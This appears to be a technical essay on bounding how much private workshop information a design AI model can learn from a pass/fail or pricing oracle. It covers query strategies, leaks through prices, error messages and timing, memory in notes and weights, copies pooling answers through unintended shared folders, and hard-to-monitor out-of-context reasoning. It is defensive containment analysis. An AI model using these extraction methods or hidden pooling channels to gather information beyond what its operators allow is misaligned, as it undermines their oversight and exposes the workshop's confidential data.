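The closest match to a pass/fail oracle is a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on it. Each model was given three numbers that fit a hidden rule. It then had up to 45 turns to propose other triples and revise its guess at the rule, learning only whether each triple fit. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without step-by-step reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 11 turns when it succeeded.

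Models often wasted queries by testing triples that fit their current guess. Qwen3-32B did this about seven times in eight, even with step-by-step reasoning, and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro did it about three times in five. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) explains that such queries cannot expose the error when the true rule is broader than the guess, because everything that fits the guess also fits the rule.

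A design model could make the same mistake with walls. If it believed that the minimum thickness was 2 mm and submitted only thicker walls, they would all pass, and it would never discover that the workshop could make walls of 0.8 mm. Its parts would be heavier than necessary. The habit of submitting only designs it expects to pass would also help keep the workshop's limits secret, but this protection is weak because a prompt can reduce the habit. When Jhaveri and colleagues told models to consider counterexamples or opposites, average success rose from 42% to 56%.

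*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) measured how much information models gained by asking yes-or-no questions in a game. Models with stronger reasoning gained more, especially early in the game, though the gains shrank as the possibilities narrowed.

However, the most informative query is not always the best one for a language model. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari, 2026) combined a language model that proposed rules with a Bayesian procedure that weighed them. Choosing the most informative queries worked well for rules with exceptions. For simple rules, testing examples that fit the current best guess worked better, because the answers to the most informative queries led the language model to propose invalid or overly specific rules.

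More recent models have done well on tasks with answers that give more information than pass or fail. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got much closer to the minimum of a two-variable test function than a standard statistical optimizer did, though the optimizer did better on a three-variable function.

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) set a much harder task. Agents had to rebuild 18 hidden digital circuits, including processors and image decoders, by sending signals to their pins and reading the outputs. In the black-box condition, the agents did not know what the circuit was for. GPT-6 Astra built a replacement that passed every hidden test in 12 of 36 trials, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 14. They made a median of 61 and 53 calls to the testing tool, respectively. The other four models never succeeded. One call can run many tests and return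 many bits, so these counts are not comparable with counts of pass/fail queries.

The failures in this experiment resemble Angluin's hard case. Sixteen submissions scored above 99% but still failed at least one hidden test. In one example from Gou and colleagues, a rebuilt image decoder handles an uninterrupted stream but fails if the device receiving its output stalls. An agent that never tests a stall cannot discover the fault. A design model could similarly miss rare exceptions in a workshop's rules, but operators should not expect it to miss a simple limit like a minimum wall thickness, even if it chooses its questions poorly.

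## What prices, explanations and delays reveal

A pass/fail answer carries at most one bit, but most designers also want to know what a part will cost and, if a workshop can't make it, why. Each extra signal can leak more information, even one that the oracle's operators never meant to send.

A price quoted in whole cents from $1 to $1,000 can take 99,901 values, so one quote can carry up to log₂ 99,901, or about 16.6 bits. If the oracle reports only which of eight price bands the part falls into, the answer carries at most 3 bits. If the design model could already predict the price to within $5 either way, the exact figure would add at most about 10 bits.

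### Recovering a price formula

Suppose a workshop charges for metal by mass, for machine time by the minute and for each setup, which means each time a worker clamps the part in a new position. It also adds a fixed charge:

price = a · mass + b · minutes + c · setups + d.

The four coefficients are institutional information. To find them, the design model requests quotes for four parts.

| Part | Mass | Machine time | Setups | Quote |
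|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 kg | 10 min | 1 | $80.70 |
| B | 2 kg | 10 min | 1 | $83.90 |
| C | 1 kg | 20 min | 1 | $95.20 |
| D | 1 kg | 10 min | 2 | $118.70 |

Part B has one more kilogram of metal than part A and costs $3.20 more, so a is $3.20 per kilogram. The extra ten minutes for part C cost $14.50, so b is $1.45 per minute. The second setup for part D costs $38, which is c. Subtracting part A's charges for metal, time and setups from its price leaves a fixed charge of $25. If each query revealed only whether a part cost less than some amount, the model would need up to 17 queries to find each price, or 68 for all four.

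The four parts have to differ in ways that let the model tell the charges apart. For example, if machining time were always proportional to weight, no number of quotes could separate the charge for metal from the charge for time. The model also has to estimate the machining time, which depends partly on the workshop's machines. If it overestimates the time for every part by 20%, its estimate of b will be too low, but it will still predict prices correctly.

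Once the model has learned the coefficients, it can predict every later quote, so those quotes leak nothing more until the workshop changes its rates. The total leakage therefore depends on how much there is to learn about the formula, and can be far below 16.6 bits times the number of quotes.

Price bands make the formula harder to recover, mainly by increasing the number of queries. If the eight bands are equally wide, each covers about $125, and all four parts fall into the cheapest one. But the model could use a binary search to find how much heavier a part must be to cross into the next band. If the band boundaries are known, each crossing gives an exact price for one design, and four suitable crossings would replace the four quotes.

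A precise total can also reveal several rates at once. Suppose a workshop charges a whole number of dollars, from 0 to 9, for each hole, slot and bend, and quotes only the total for an order. If an order with 1 hole, 10 slots and 100 bends costs $738, the workshop must charge $7 for a bend, $3 for a slot and $8 for a hole, because no other combination gives that total.

*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) used the same idea to extract hidden answers from a machine learning contest. For each of 512 medical images, contestants submitted a probability for each of three categories. Up to five times a day, they could get a score called the log loss, which is the average of log(1/p) over the images, where p is the probability they gave the correct category. Whitehill chose the probabilities for a few images so that each possible set of correct answers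 for them would produce a different score.

Most of the queries covered six images, which have 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of answers, or about 9.5 bits. Fewer than 100 queries revealed all 512 answers, which amount to about 811 bits. Yes-or-no feedback would have required at least 812 queries. Whitehill achieved a perfect score and ranked fourth of 848 contestants without training a classifier.

The score's limited precision restricted how much each query could reveal. Whitehill could not find probabilities that worked for seven images in one query, because some sets of answers gave scores too close together to distinguish. The attack also revealed nothing about images outside the scored set, and Whitehill fell to 225th when the organizers calculated the final ranking on a larger set. Similarly, quotes for milled parts reveal little to a design model about a workshop's charges for welding.

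A design model would have a harder task than Whitehill did. Contestants knew the scoring formula and could submit almost any probabilities, whereas a workshop's formula may be secret and have special cases, and a query has to describe a plausible part.

### What quote services return

Commercial quote services return a lot of information besides the price. i.materialise's *Pricing by Model ID API* describes how a program can request prices from the company's 3D printing service for several quantities, materials and finishes at once. The response gives each price to the cent, along with the part's dimensions, volume and surface area. The company also offers a version that calculates prices from those measurements without the design file. If the formula is a weighted sum of the three dimensions, volume and surface area, plus a fixed charge, six well-chosen quotes would be enough to work it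 out for one material and finish. In the documentation's sample response, a cube 1 mm on each side costs €5.00. If that is a real price, nearly all of it must be a fixed or minimum charge, so a single quote for a tiny part can reveal that charge.

Sculpteo's *Obtaining the 3D printing price of a design* describes a response that includes the price with and without a discount, the expected delivery date and the current shipping delay in days for the chosen material. A change in that delay could reveal how busy the factory is, even if the price stays the same. Xometry offers economy, standard and expedited lead times, and it updates prices and lead times as the customer changes the part's settings. It warns that lead times vary with material availability and other factors.

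These services also make experimentation easy. Quickparts, for example, invites customers to test unlimited "what-if" scenarios to see how changes in design or quantity affect the price. This helps customers find a cheaper design, but it would also let a design model make unlimited queries.

### Resubmitting the same part

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, explained why prices contain so much information. He argued that an economy depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine or a surplus stock of material, which is close to what institutional information means here. This knowledge is scattered among many people, and no central planner can collect it all, but a price condenses its practical consequences into a number.

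In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared. Tin users don't need to know which happened, because the higher price gives them a reason to use less either way. This is a good argument for a cost oracle, since a design model could also economize on tin without learning anything about mines. But it also implies that a change in price reveals information about supply and demand.

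A design model can isolate that news by submitting the same part again later. Suppose it submits part A in October and again in March, when the price has risen from $80.70 to $82.30. The part and the physics are the same, so the workshop or its market must have changed. The model then resubmits the other three parts and gets quotes of $87.10, $96.80 and $120.30. The price difference between parts A and B has grown from $3.20 to $4.80, while the other differences are unchanged. The model can infer that the charge for metal has risen by 50% and that the other rates are the same.

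Protolabs Network, a marketplace for outside manufacturers, tells customers in *How to get a quote* that its prices change frequently with availability across its global supply chain. Customers can lock a price for 30 days, but they must start a new version of the quote to change the part. *Xometry's AI-Powered Platform Offers Flexible, Transparent Pricing* (Contreras, 2025) describes a similar 30-day guarantee.

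Quotes can also reveal tariffs. Protolabs' *Tariff FAQ* says that tariffs depend on the country of manufacture, the raw materials and the part's intended use, and that the company includes them in the quoted cost. Prototypes are often exempt, so the company asks customers whether their parts are prototypes or commercial products. Its *Cutting Through the Tariff Noise* (2026) goes further and describes prototypes as duty free. A design model that could change this classification might submit the same part as a prototype and as a commercial product, then attribute the price difference to a tariff. It could then infer that the part, or something in it, came from abroad.

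Operators can prevent this comparison by setting the label themselves. They can also use the same price list for a whole project, so that resubmitting a part reveals nothing new, but the model may then optimize its design for outdated prices.

### What a price cannot reveal

The model can calculate from the four quotes that the charge for metal rose by 50%, but it cannot determine why. The government may have imposed a tariff, a steel mill may have closed, another industry may have started buying more steel, or the workshop may have increased its profit margin. Any of these could produce the same four quotes.

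More queries can narrow the possibilities. If prices for every kind of imported steel rise on the same day, a tariff is a likely cause. If only one thickness becomes more expensive, the workshop may be short of that stock. A model can also use public information. A University of Washington purchasing page describes a US tariff of 10–15% that was due to expire on July 24 unless Congress extended it. If the price of an imported part fell on July 25, a model that had read the page could reasonably guess that the tariff had expired.

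Other facts stay hidden however many parts the model submits. The workshop's rate of $1.45 per minute may cover wages, rent, electricity, loan payments and profit. If these costs affect the price only through their total, the model cannot work out each one from quotes made at one time. Quotes made over several months might help, for example if electricity became more expensive and nothing else changed.

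A quote from a marketplace with thousands of suppliers is even harder to trace to a particular workshop. Xometry's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, lists part geometry, tolerances, past transactions and supplier performance among the data that its quoting system analyzes. The company is also investing in personalized prices that account for each customer's price sensitivity. A higher quote could therefore reflect a shortage, or it could reflect the system's estimate of what this customer will pay, which would leak information about the customer.

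This ambiguity disappears if the oracle itemizes the price. Fictiv, another quote service, labels shipping costs that include tariffs and duties. According to the University of Washington page, some suppliers list tariffs separately, while others include them in the cost of the goods. A separate tariff line may help a human buyer with bookkeeping, but it also shows the design model the cause that a single total would hide.

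### Error messages and comments

An explanation can replace a series of pass/fail queries. When a part is too large or too small for a material, i.materialise returns an error with the allowed range in millimeters. For a ceramic part with thin walls, it returns the minimum thickness. The search for the 0.8 mm wall limit took ten queries, but a message like this would reveal it in one.

Operators could name the fault without giving the limit. If a workshop has forty limits, naming the one that a part broke takes at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. This would identify the dimension to change, but the model would still have to search for an acceptable value. Sculpteo's documentation gives an example of a vaguer message, a warning that a design "has fine details which might break", with no minimum size stated.

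A series of harmless-looking messages can reveal more than people expect. Chip companies often buy parts of a design from other firms, which encrypt the files to keep customers from reading or copying them. The customer's design software can decrypt the files internally and use them in a larger chip. The industry standard for this process, IEEE P1735, recommended informative error messages and described the risk of losing value as "little to none" for designs of any real complexity.

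In *Standardizing Bad Cryptographic Practice* (2017), Chhotaray, Nahiyan and colleagues recovered essentially all of an encrypted file's text without the decryption key. They repeatedly gave the software altered copies of the file and observed which errors appeared. The errors depended on the hidden text, so each response ruled out some possibilities. Removing one revealing type of error would not have solved the problem, because another type still let them recover about 98% of the text.

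The software also reported where each error occurred, which let the researchers test many parts of the text at once. For a file of 1,000 encrypted blocks, this reduced the maximum number of decryptions from about 4.1 billion to 128,000, though it recovered only about 85% of the text. The CERT Coordination Center's security notice *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) confirmed that attackers could use design software as an oracle to decrypt these files.

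The example shows why operators should assess the whole transcript rather than each message separately, although a factory's rule set is different from an encrypted file and a design model might not be trying to extract the rules. Chhotaray and colleagues' main recommendation was that the software check files for alterations and reject every altered file with the same error. A manufacturability oracle can't do this because its purpose is to judge altered designs.

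Comments written by human reviewers are harder to control. Suppose a reviewer writes, "We can't bend this until the narrow die is back from repair, but a 3 mm radius would work." The comment reveals that the workshop has a narrow die, which is temporarily unavailable, and tools for a 3 mm radius. A comment of twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to about 266 bits. Ordinary sentences carry much less because their words are partly predictable, but operators can't easily calculate how much less. Comments may also reveal things about the reviewer, the kind of information Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to withhold.

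Operators could limit the reviewer to sixteen standard comments, so each answer would carry at most 4 bits. The reviewer could no longer describe an unusual problem, but the limit would prevent accidental remarks about suppliers or customers.

### Refusals and delays

If an oracle can return "refused" as well as "pass" or "fail", the limit on the information in each answer rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Refusals are usually rare, so they add little on average. But if an oracle refuses 2% of queries and the model can't predict which ones, each refusal carries about 5.6 bits.

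The reason for a refusal can also reveal information. For example, i.materialise gives no online price when the price is too high, so a model could search for the cutoff. If an oracle answers questions about every alloy except one, the model may infer that the exception involves a sensitive customer or an export rule. Operators could return "fail" in these cases to hide the refusal among ordinary failures, but the model may then waste some queries.

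Sometimes a customer can see that a part would be refused before asking for a quote. SendCutSend prevents customers from selecting materials for which a part is the wrong size, so one upload checks the part against the size limits of every material on the menu. SendCutSend publishes these limits, so its menu reveals nothing secret, but a similar menu at a private workshop could leak information about many limits at once.

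Response times can reveal information even when the answer is a single word. Protolabs Network's *FAQs* states that the service quotes 98% of parts instantly and answers custom requests and parts needing manual review within 48 hours. A delay therefore suggests that the part was unusual enough to need a person's attention. If a reviewer replies only during working hours, the times of the replies may also reveal the workshop's time zone.

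Automated checks can have a similar problem. Suppose a program checks a part's size, then its wall thickness, then whether the material is in stock, and stops at the first fault. Even if the answer is meant to hide the reason for a failure, a fast "fail" suggests that the part is the wrong size, while a slow one suggests that the material is unavailable. Chhotaray and colleagues warned about this kind of leak in chip design software and recommended that the software complete a later check even when an earlier one has failed.

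Response times can be a side channel, the security term for a source of information other than the intended answer. A design model can use response times only if it can measure them, for example from timestamps in the oracle's replies. Operators can remove the timestamps and release all answers on a fixed schedule, such as once a day. The schedule has to allow for the slowest check, or a late answer will still reveal that its check took longer.

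### What secure computation can hide

Secure computation, a technique from cryptography, restricts what two parties learn from each other more systematically. It lets them calculate a result from their private data while revealing only that result. In a well-known example, two millionaires find out which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth. Checking a wall's thickness against a workshop's minimum is the same problem, because it compares two private numbers.

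The design model's operators would supply the part, and the factory would supply its rule set. Their computers would exchange encrypted or scrambled values and carry out the check without either side seeing the other's data. The design model would receive only "pass" or "fail". Protocols usually perform the same operations in the same order whatever the data, so the amount of work does not reveal which rule the part broke. Careless handling of errors or network delays could still reintroduce side channels.

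Under the standard definition of security, this protection ensures only that a party learns nothing from the messages it receives beyond what it could work out from its own data and the result. The result itself still leaks as much as before. If the design model runs the wall check ten times with well-chosen thicknesses, it still finds the 0.8 mm limit. If the agreed result is a price to the cent, four runs still reveal the four coefficients.

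Secure computation is also much slower than ordinary calculation, and it requires a rule set that a program can apply, so it cannot hide the comments or habits of a human reviewer. It does hide the design from the factory, which customers may want, but then the factory cannot see the queries and notice that someone is searching for its limits. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how many queries to allow and what each answer may contain.

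## Where the design model keeps what it learns

Suppose the design model has used ten queries to find that a workshop's minimum wall thickness is 0.8 mm. The leak is limited to that task unless the number is kept afterward. If it is kept, every later task starts with it, and the leaks from many tasks add up. The number can stay in the model's context, in written notes, in the model's weights, or in the memories of the people who pick designs and set the next task.

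### The current context

The context is the text that a model can read while it works, including its instructions, its earlier attempts and the oracle's answers. An answer stays there until the session ends or the context fills up and the software drops or summarizes older text. Operators can clear the context by starting a new session.

The context is short-lived, but a model can use whatever is in it, even on a subject that its developers kept out of its training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained on data from which text related to biological threats had been filtered out. The models lacked this knowledge and were slow to acquire it when further trained on such text. But they could still use the information when it appeared in their context, for example through a search tool. Similarly, a design model that was never trained on text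 about manufacturing could apply the 0.8 mm limit as soon as its transcript reveals it.

### Written notes

Many AI systems save text notes for later sessions. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of feedback in words, distinguishes systems that critique and revise their current answer from those with an experiential memory, which keeps lessons between episodes. Saved notes last until someone deletes them, and anyone with access can copy them. Because the notes are readable, unlike model weights, operators can check them for institutional information.

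*EvoDRC* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that repairs chip layouts and keeps notes on what worked. The system takes a layout and a list of its violations from a design rule check, divides the layout into small regions, and assigns an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each. The agent can move, resize, add or delete wires and vias (the vertical connections between layers). Before submitting a repair, it can rerun the check on its region, test whether the circuit is still connected, and see which neighboring objects the edit would touch.

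The system discards the agents' trial edits and records their final repairs, along with how each changed the number of violations. One agent then uses the latest records to revise the notes, which Wu and colleagues call skill files, while another writes a fresh version from the full history. A script rejects versions that cite nonexistent records, contain hedges like "maybe", or use "never" or "always" without citing a record. A third agent chooses between the remaining versions, and the repair agents receive the chosen file in the next round.

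The first skill files came from a different and much smaller chip design, an adder with 37 violations that Wu and colleagues had repaired by hand. They then ran the system for up to five rounds on seven layouts with 1,628 violations in total. They also ran it with one component removed at a time.

| Setup | Violations left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 432 | 73.5% |
| Skill files never updated | 561 | 65.5% |
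| Layouts not divided into regions | 829 | 49.1% |
| No skill files from the adder | 899 | 44.8% |

The notes from the adder made more difference than the updates did, even though the adder had a substantially different mix of violations. This is the more worrying result for leakage because those notes carried lessons from one task to another. The exact gaps are uncertain because Wu and colleagues report only one set of counts for each setup. New notes did not always help. On one layout, violations rose from 145 to 233 in the round after the first update, then fell to 109 by the end.

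However, the agents were given the rules. Each skill file included the checker's own code for that layer, and the agents also saw images from the rule manual. The experiment shows that notes can retain feedback about how to satisfy known rules, but not that agents could recover hidden rules from verdicts alone.

To erase notes like these, operators would have to delete the records as well as the skill files. Otherwise, the agent that works from the full history could write the files again.

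### The weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Whatever training stores in them lasts as long as the model does and passes to every copy, and operators can't read it as they could read a note. The reliable way to erase it is to restore the weights saved before that training. This is easier if the developers trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed, because they can delete the adapter.

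In *SCALE*, Ho, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a checker's answers to train a model for chip processes below 2 nanometers, where many of the rules are confidential. Finished layouts contain few violations, so the researchers had to generate some. They wrote the shapes in 1,000 pieces of real layouts as text, hid some of the shapes, and trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to fill them in. They then prompted this model for arrangements likely to break particular rules and sampled about 15,000 layouts. An industrial design rule checker labeled the layouts with the rules they broke and where they broke them.

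Gemini 3 Pro, the teacher model, was given the layouts and their violation reports and generated the reasoning that led to each broken rule. The researchers removed the 13.4% of these explanations that failed their checks on the rule, location or measurements. They added exercises in counting and locating shapes, for a total of about 34,000 examples, and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text.

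The fine-tuned model acts as an adviser. Given an image of the faulty region, the checker's report and a description of the rule, it returns a likely cause, the shapes involved and three possible fixes. A coding agent then has 30 minutes to edit the layout and can run the checker after each change. Ho and colleagues tested this on 100 real violations from a chip design that the model had not seen. A repair counted only if it caused no new violations and preserved the circuit.

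With the adviser's help, Claude Code solved 88 cases instead of 63, and Codex solved 97 instead of 85. Most of Claude Code's improvement came from enclosure rules, which govern how far metal must extend around a via. It solved 32 of the 39 enclosure cases with advice and 11 without. Each agent attempted each case only once.

SCALE has the same limitation as EvoDRC as evidence about hidden rules, because the adviser and the coding agents received rule descriptions throughout. The training labels also gave far more information than a verdict, since they identified the broken rule and its location. Some of what the model retained in its weights may be a general ability to read layouts. With five tries, its score for identifying broken rules rose from 47.4 to 61.6 out of 100 after fine-tuning, while its score for locating violations nearly tripled, from 12.4 to 35.6.

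Weights can also preserve rules that no longer apply. The 100 test violations came from a design that had passed an earlier version of the rules but failed the latest one. An adviser trained on the earlier version might recommend a repair that is no longer legal, and nobody could find and correct the outdated rule in its weights as they could in a note.

An experiment with a board game comes closer to testing whether a model's weights can absorb a hidden rule from verdicts. In *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to clear nine colored shapes from a board by moving each one to a corner bucket. A hidden rule determined which moves were legal. After each attempted move, the only feedback was whether the game had accepted the move, rejected it or treated the piece as immovable.

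The networks learned to match each color to a bucket more easily than to remove the colors in a particular order, and ordering rules with added conditions were the hardest. Rules about position were easiest when the network saw the board as a grid, while rules about color or shape were among the easiest when it saw a list of objects. These results support the idea that training on verdicts can put a hidden rule into a network's weights. But each network trained on only one simple rule, for up to 10,000 games, and could also see its last six successful moves.

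### How much a pass/fail reward can store

Mathew and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high reward. The reward could be an oracle's verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The 2025 article *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that policy gradient methods, the most common type of reinforcement learning for language models, learn roughly one bit per attempt.

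The estimate comes from the form of the update to the weights. Each update multiplies a direction by a number called the advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The direction depends only on the model's own attempt, so the oracle's information can enter only through the advantage. Let G be the update, A the advantage and R the institutional information behind the verdict. Given the training so far,

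I(G;R) ≤ H(A).

If the expected reward is fixed in advance, a pass/fail verdict allows only two values of A, so H(A) is at most 1 bit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) similarly calculates that k attempts at one problem provide at most k bits of useful information. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems, so it could have learned at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. The smallest adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store those bits.

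The actual amount is often much lower. If one design in 68 passes, each verdict carries an average of 0.11 bits. Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model whose designs never pass learns nothing. It also cautions that the estimate may apply only to policy gradient methods. A method that trained the model to predict the oracle's behavior could extract more information from each attempt.

Operators might give partial credit to help a model that rarely passes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model began with an average reward of 0.022 on a programming task. It improved quickly under a scheme that also rewarded programs that compiled but failed verification. A manufacturability oracle could likewise give partial credit to a part that meets thirty of forty limits, but each reward would then reveal more than a pass-or-fail verdict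 would.

Even a few bits can change a model's behavior substantially. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, accepts the estimate of one bit per attempt but argues that those bits are unusually useful. Ordinary training on text provides far more bits, but most of them help predict incidental words. A reward concerns only success at the task, so a few rewards can be enough to teach a skill the model almost has.

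In an extreme case, Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes. A workshop's forty limits, at ten bits each, would take up 50 bytes, so a lack of space in the weights is unlikely to protect the workshop.

The training method strongly affects which facts a model stores. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) planted random codes among simple questions about personnel records. Training an adapter on the written answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of adapter stored none of the information, because the model could learn a code only by guessing it and receiving a reward. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly. Even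 for the two-digit codes that appeared most often, at most 10 of its 1,536 guesses were correct.

Reinforcement learning stored some information about answers the model could already produce. On three-digit addition, which the model usually got right before training, reinforcement learning stored about 57 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples. Training on written answers stored about 193 bits and reached similar final accuracy.

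A workshop's limits probably resemble the addition problems more than the codes. A design model will often try a wall of 0.8 or 1 mm, so rewards can teach it which one the workshop accepts. It's much less likely to try the only permitted combination of twenty features. Ordinary limits are therefore the most likely to enter the weights through verdicts, while arbitrary facts, such as a supplier's name, are fairly safe. Those facts lose that protection if developers save the transcripts and train the model on them as text.

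The effect of rewards also depends on earlier training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's reasoning to a new kind of context only if its original training had included some examples of that context, though about 1% was enough. A design model with no manufacturing data might therefore learn slowly from an oracle's rewards, but a filter that missed 1% of the data might provide little protection.

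### Facts that no single answer states

Removing sensitive facts from the transcripts before training on them may not be enough, because a model can infer a fact from many examples that don't state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances from known cities to places identified only by labels like "City 50337", which stood for Paris. They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the labelled place and added noise to the distances. The model could then often identify the place's country and even name a common food there, although no training example mentioned either.

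If an oracle gave shipping times from an unnamed factory to several cities, training on those times could locate the factory in much the same way. In another of their experiments, which is closer to pass/fail answers, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could then identify whether a coin was biased. Each example contained at most one bit of information, and the models had to combine more than a hundred examples.

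In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" to mean reaching conclusions that require reasoning absent from the model's context. Such reasoning is hard to monitor because the model may never write down the steps. In the experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did better after training on the examples than when up to 200 of them were in its context, though the researchers did not let it reason step by step. The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some simple mathematical functions. GPT-4 generally did better on the tasks that both models attempted.

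Later work found related abilities. Evans describes a model that was trained to make risky financial choices, without any mention of risk, and then described itself as "risk-loving". In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making decisions, and the models could then report those weights accurately. A design model trained on a workshop's decisions might similarly be able to report how the workshop trades off cost against speed. Operators could look for leaks by asking the model about such trade-offs, but a failure to answer would not prove that its parameters contain no information about them.

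In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models trained to reason before answering could combine facts they had seen separately during training. They could also do this with a second set of facts that had not been used to train their reasoning. A design model might therefore learn about a press in one project and a supplier in another, then connect them in a third.

### The people who choose designs

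The people who work with the design model can also remember an answer. An engineer who sees that the workshop rejected every wall thinner than 0.8 mm may specify 0.8 mm in the next task. Wu and colleagues modeled their skill files on how engineers who repair layouts reuse what worked on earlier ones.

People can pass on information without stating it. If an engineer picks one of sixteen designs because the workshop can make it and starts the next task from it, the choice can convey up to 4 bits. The design may reveal more, since its dimensions show what the workshop can handle. Developers make similar choices when they test several prompts or model versions and keep the one whose parts pass most often.

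This information lasts as long as people remember it or keep the files. Operators can't erase it on demand, but they can restrict how it returns to the model. For example, they could have someone who hasn't seen any verdicts write the next task, or they could settle a whole series of tasks before the first query. Both measures prevent engineers from using what they have learned to set better tasks.

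### What a reset erases

The reset that Drexler proposed before each new task is complete only if it clears the context, deletes the notes and restores the original weights. Suppose a model gets ten pass/fail queries per task. With a complete reset each time, it never holds more than 10 bits from the oracle. Without resets, it could accumulate up to 1,000 bits over a hundred tasks. With resets, however, the model must find the 0.8 mm limit again each time it needs it.

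The saved state must also be free of information from the oracle. If developers saved the weights after training on the oracle's answers, restoring them brings back whatever the model learned from those answers. A newer replacement model has the same problem if its training data includes old transcripts or approved designs.

Information can return to a design model as text even after its weights are reset. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested formulas for scoring a model's answers to math problems. It trained a separate adapter for each formula and unloaded that adapter after the test so that no learned behavior would leak into the next trial. But after each round, it gave a ranked summary of the results to another language model, which wrote the next ten formulas. The summary was meant to improve later formulas. A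 design project that resets its model but keeps a progress report would pass on information in the same way.

### Copies that pool their answers

Developers often run many copies of a model at once, and resetting each copy does little if the copies share what they learn. Suppose forty copies each have ten queries and each searches for a different limit. Each copy learns at most 10 bits from its own queries, but together they can find all forty limits, or about 400 bits. Even allowing each copy only one query may not be enough. If 999 copies each test a different wall thickness and share the answers, they can find the minimum to within 0.005 mm.

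The copies can pool answers through any of the places already described. EvoDRC does this by design, with agents that work on separate regions and add their repairs to a common database. Reinforcement learning does it whenever rewards from many attempts update the same weights. Adapters make pooling across organizations easier because they are small files that anyone with the same base model can load. Tan and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 10 megabytes of information.

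Copies may also find a channel nobody intended, such as a temporary folder they can all read and write. Operators who want to limit what a group of copies can learn about a workshop should therefore set one query budget for the whole group, unless they can be confident the copies are isolated.

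## Upper limits on leakage from counting answers

Before the first query, an oracle's operators need to know how much a design model could learn about a workshop, whatever parts it submits and however well it reasons. They can find an upper limit by counting the possible transcripts. If there are only 1,024, the model can learn at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits from the one that occurs.

### Counting every possible answer

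If each query has m possible answers, n queries can produce at most mⁿ different sequences of answers. With R for the institutional information and T for the transcript, this gives

I(R;T) ≤ log₂(mⁿ) = n · log₂ m.

The queries add nothing to the count, because the model chooses each one using only the answers it has already received and, perhaps, random numbers independent of the workshop.

| What the oracle returns | Possible answers | Most that 100 queries can leak |
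|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 100 bits |
| Pass, fail or refused | 3 | 158 bits |
| One of eight price bands | 8 | 300 bits |
| How many of forty limits the part broke | 41 | 536 bits |
| A price in whole cents from $1 to $1,000 | 99,901 | 1,661 bits |

These figures hold only if m counts every answer the model can tell apart. If a "pass" or a "fail" can arrive after any of ten distinguishable delays, there are 20 possible answers instead of two, and the limit for 100 queries rises from 100 bits to 432. The query count n has to include queries from all copies of the model that share answers. The formula covers only what the oracle returns, not what the customer's instructions give away.

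The limit is the same whether or not the model adapts its queries. Boreale and Pampaloni's *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* represents a questioning strategy as a tree, with a query at each fork and a branch for each answer. A tree of ten pass/fail queries has at most 1,024 endpoints, whichever queries the model chooses. Kaneko and Baldwin's *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) handles adaptive queries with the chain rule of information theory, which adds up what each answer reveals beyond the earlier ones. Each answer adds at most log₂ m bits.

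Choosing queries based on earlier answers saves queries, as in the search for the wall limit, but banning this doesn't lower the upper limit on leakage for a given number of queries. Boreale and Pampaloni also prove that when answers contain no randomness, a fixed list of queries reveals at least as much as an adaptive strategy if the list includes every query the strategy might use.

### Stopping at the first pass

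Operators can reduce the number of possible transcripts dramatically by ending the session as soon as a design passes. The first pass can come on query 1, query 2 and so on up to query n, or it may never come. That makes only n + 1 possible transcripts, so

I(R;T) ≤ log₂(n + 1).

For 1,000 queries, the limit is log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, compared with 1,000 bits if the model can continue after a pass.

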